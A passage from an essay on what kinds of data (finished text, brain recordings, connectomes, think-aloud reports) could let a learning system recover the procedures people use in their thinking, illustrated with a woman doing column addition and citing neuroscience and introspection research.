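*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tried the reverse by training models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting the next word well on the same texts. The models got worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that alignment with the brain is crucial for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that the training removed whatever a linear map could use to predict brain activity. This probably included information about meaning and grammar,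 which any system needs to understand sentences, whether or not it works like a brain.

The small amount of data is another obstacle. Someone who listens to stories in a scanner for 16 hours, at about 150 words a minute, hears roughly 144,000 words, while a language model may train on trillions. Researchers can record much more from animals. Serre and Pavlick describe a model trained on the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicts responses to new kinds of images and in new animals. Its parameters also reflect the types of neurons and how they connect, although nobody designed it to do this. But Serre and Pavlick say it doesn't reveal how the circuits compute.

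### How much of a brain a model has to include

Whole-brain emulation would go further than any of these models. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs through the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model would probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They argue that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

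That is surely true at grade 4, but at grade 3 it depends on the question. A few revealing mistakes in the woman's old exercise books would be enough to show that she carries digits, even though we could learn almost nothing else about her brain from the books.

The obvious starting point for an emulation is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Winding and colleagues (2023) mapped the entire brain of a fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synaptic sites. Among other things, a connectome leaves out how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Suppose two neurons excite a third, supplying 10 units of input in total. The connectome shows both connections, but not whether the two neurons supply 7 and 3 units or 3 and 7. Recording from either of the two would reveal both amounts.

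Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network, which stands for the real brain. The student had the same connections as the teacher, but its neurons and synapses had different properties. The connections were often not enough to predict the teacher's activity. Even when the network had a specific task, students could perform it with activity unlike the teacher's. But according to the summary of a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) on this work, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

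No fixed number of recorded neurons would be enough for every brain. A small subset is most likely to be enough when the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, because each recording then carries information about the others. The result also assumes that the student model has the right connections and the right kind of neuron, so that only its parameter values are unknown. If real neurons also influence one another in ways the model omits, it may fit the recorded activity and still get the unrecorded activity wrong.

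Knowing what a circuit is for can sometimes replace recordings of it. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the connections of 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. They trained it without recordings of neurons, but its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. They found that this method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in brains. This is encouraging for grade 4, but the method depends on knowing the circuit's task, and nobody can say as precisely what the human brain as a whole is for.

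Zanichelli and colleagues report rapid progress from a low base. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. But no one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Some simulations approach the human brain in size, but their neurons are greatly simplified. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex that combines connections, cell properties and recordings. After training only on responses to moving stripes, the model also reproduced responses to natural scenes. It covers a small part of the mouse's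 brain, and no model this detailed exists for a person.

Researchers also disagree about which details a model needs, which may include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need to switch neurons on or off and see what changes. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes such a test in mice, using light to control neurons. Models with some realistic features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, could predict the effects better than a standard network. If adding a detail doesn't improve predictions of how the circuit responds to such interventions, the model can probably do without it at that level of description.

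### What people say about their own thinking

Asking the woman how she added 36 and 59 is far easier than mapping her brain, but people can be wrong about their own minds. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what influences it, rather than by observing their own mental processes.

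A learner trained on such explanations would acquire the common beliefs. This may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried a 1.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports are more reliable if people say what is going through their minds while they work, without explaining it. As she adds, the woman might say "six and nine, fifteen, five, carry one". Each phrase expresses something she is attending to at that moment, so she doesn't have to remember it later or work out why it occurred to her. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, whereas asking them for explanations did change their performance. Thinking aloud still leaves out whatever never reaches attention, such as how she retrieved the fact that 6 and 9 make 15.

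Allen Newell and Simon had already used such reports to test a mechanism. *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models* (Angius, Perconti and colleagues, 2024) describes their method. Newell and Simon first asked people to think aloud while solving problems in logic or chess, identified the strategy in these reports, and wrote a program that followed it. They then gave new problems to both the person and the program, and compared what the person said with the program's record of its steps. We don't have to trust the first reports, because a strategy that someone had made up would be unlikely to keep matching on new problems.

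Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune proposed in 2023 that AI systems should learn from thoughts as well as actions, a method they called thought cloning. One part of their network learned to produce the next thought in words, and another learned to choose an action based on that thought. In a simulated world of rooms, doors and keys, the network learned faster than one that imitated only actions, and it coped better with unfamiliar tasks. But the thoughts in the data came from a program that solved the tasks, not from people. The program generated them from its own plans, so they were accurate by construction. The experiment shows that a learner can benefit from true reports of a process, but not how much it would gain from the patchy reports that people give.

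Real reports are becoming easier to collect. In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while trying to make 24 from four given numbers. Software transcribed their speech and mapped the steps they had tried. A model trained on such records could learn from the dead ends and changes of plan that a finished answer leaves out.

Reasoning models also write out steps, which can look like a person thinking aloud. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that, across seven kinds of task, such models wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. They saw this as evidence that the models' reasoning is closely aligned with people's. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that this assumes the correlation is causal. A ten-column sum takes the woman longer than a two-column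 one, and it would take her neighbour longer too. Difficulty can slow two quite different procedures, so comparing problems that are equally hard for one procedure but not for the other would be more informative.

### Which data could support which grade

Each kind of data extends what a learner could recover in a different direction.

| Data | What they could support |
|---|---|
| Finished text | Grade 2 for familiar kinds of case, if the learner's inductive bias is suitable |
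| Choices, mistakes and response times | Grade 3 where rival procedures go wrong or slow down in different ways |
| Thinking aloud | Grade 3 for the steps that people attend to |
| Brain scans of people listening or reading | Some of the distinctions needed for grade 3, but rarely the steps |
| Recordings combined with interventions | Grade 3, including steps that nobody can report |
| A connectome with recordings and interventions | A model of the mechanism (grade 4), so far only for small circuits and with many details missing |

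More physical detail is not always more useful. A scan that averages over thousands of neurons may reveal less about the woman's procedure than the words "carry one" spoken at the right moment. If she knows several procedures, a connectome alone would not show which one she is using today.

An experimenter could also intervene without surgery, by asking the woman and her neighbour to think aloud and distracting each of them with a question halfway through a sum. She should then sometimes write 85 and he should sometimes write 96, the mistakes typical of their procedures. Records of many such trials would still be human outputs, so a learner could train on them like any other text, but they would contain evidence about the steps that ordinary text leaves out.
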